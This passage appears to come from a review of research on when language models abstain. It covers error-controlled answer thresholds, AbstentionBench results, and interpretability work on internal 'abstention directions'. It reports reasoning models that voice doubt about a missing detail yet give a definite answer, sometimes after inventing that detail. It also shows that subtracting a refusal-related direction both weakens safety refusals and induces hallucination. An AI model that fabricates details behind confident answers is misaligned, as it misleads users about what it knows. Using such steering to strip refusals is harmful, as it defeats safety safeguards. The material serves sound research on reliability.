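2. Run the system on a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers.
3. For each threshold, count the errors among the answers it would release, and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate that allows for luck in the sample.
4. Use the loosest threshold whose upper limit is at most 10%. If there is none, report that the system can't meet the target.

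With at least 95% probability, either the method finds no threshold or the true error rate among released answers is at most 10%.

The simplest upper limit is the observed error rate plus √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)), where K is the number of thresholds, δ is the acceptable chance of failure and n is the number of released answers. With 20 thresholds and 100 released answers that are all correct, the limit is still 17%, so the operator couldn't certify a 10% error rate. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives about 6% for the same data and would pass, so the choice of formula can determine whether the system answers any questions.

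The guarantee assumes that calibration questions and future questions are drawn independently from the same population. If an operator calibrates on trivia and users ask about tax law, the guarantee no longer applies, and the results on NQ-Open show how far off a threshold can then be. The guarantee also covers only the average over all released answers. A system could meet a 10% error limit overall and still be wrong 30% of the time for one group of users or on one topic.

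The proof requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and a stricter limit when the list is longer. The published algorithm instead tries every confidence score in the calibration set without tightening the limit, so the proof doesn't cover systems that copy it.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Most developers train their models to give correct answers. In the Llama table above, rewarding only correct answers eliminated abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in models trained to reason at length. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and contains over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, for example because they lack needed details, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog and includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

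Two reasoning models abstained on such questions 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. Letting the models reason for longer generally made them more accurate on answerable questions, but it did not improve abstention and often made it worse. The models often expressed doubt about a missing detail in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer, sometimes because they had invented the detail.

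Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a family of open models, Tülu 3, after successive stages of training. Imitating good replies and learning from human preferences mostly increased abstention. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program verified as correct, reduced it. Reasoning models differ from their predecessors in several ways, but this result supports the view that rewards for correctness are at least partly responsible for their lower abstention. A prompt describing when to abstain restored some abstention without making the models decline many more answerable questions.

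The 24% figure comes from only two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, both now old. Later evidence is mixed. In Ren and colleagues' tests of Qwen3, thinking versions were worse at recognising their limits in mathematics, but three of the five were better on factual questions. When GPT-6 Astra can't answer an obscure question correctly, it gives a wrong answer much less often than its predecessor did. Greater capability therefore doesn't inevitably reduce abstention, although Astra's figure concerns questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, while AbstentionBench mostly tests defective questions.

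### What happens inside the model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how a model decides whether to answer. According to a summary by Itai and colleagues, the model has an internal circuit that makes it decline by default. When the model recognises the name of a person or thing, other features suppress that circuit and the model answers. Lindsey and colleagues could cause both refusals and hallucinations by intervening in these features.

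This mechanism suggests one way that hallucinations arise. A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. A model that has often read about Adam Kalai's research might recognise his name, which would switch off the default refusal, and then have to guess his birthday, which it has never seen. The default would work better for a completely unfamiliar name. By this account, models should be most likely to invent facts about people and things they recognise but know little about.

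Itai and colleagues looked for the internal signals behind abstention in two small models, mainly Qwen3-4B. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the feature that should cause abstention, such as whether a novel was real or invented. They averaged the difference in internal activity over 64 pairs to get an "abstention direction". They found one direction each for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests.

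Adding a direction to the activations in the model's middle layers generally made the model abstain more, and subtracting the direction made it abstain less. Adding the direction also made the model decline more questions that it should have answered. The intervention therefore works like a change in the model's threshold for abstaining and doesn't make it better at telling which questions to decline.

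The three directions overlap slightly. Their cosine similarities, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, were between 0.09 and 0.19, whereas two random directions in a space of that size would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The overlap was enough to affect behaviour. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests and asked who played an invented film character, the model named an invented actress. Without the intervention, it had replied that it did not know the character. Editing a model to refuse fewer harmless requests could therefore also make it hallucinate more, and trying to reduce its "I don't know" replies could weaken its safety refusals.

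Itai and colleagues derived the direction for missing knowledge from questions about invented names, so it may represent an unfamiliar name rather than a missing fact, which would fit Anthropic's finding. Their tests don't show whether it would help when a person's name is familiar but their birthday is unknown.
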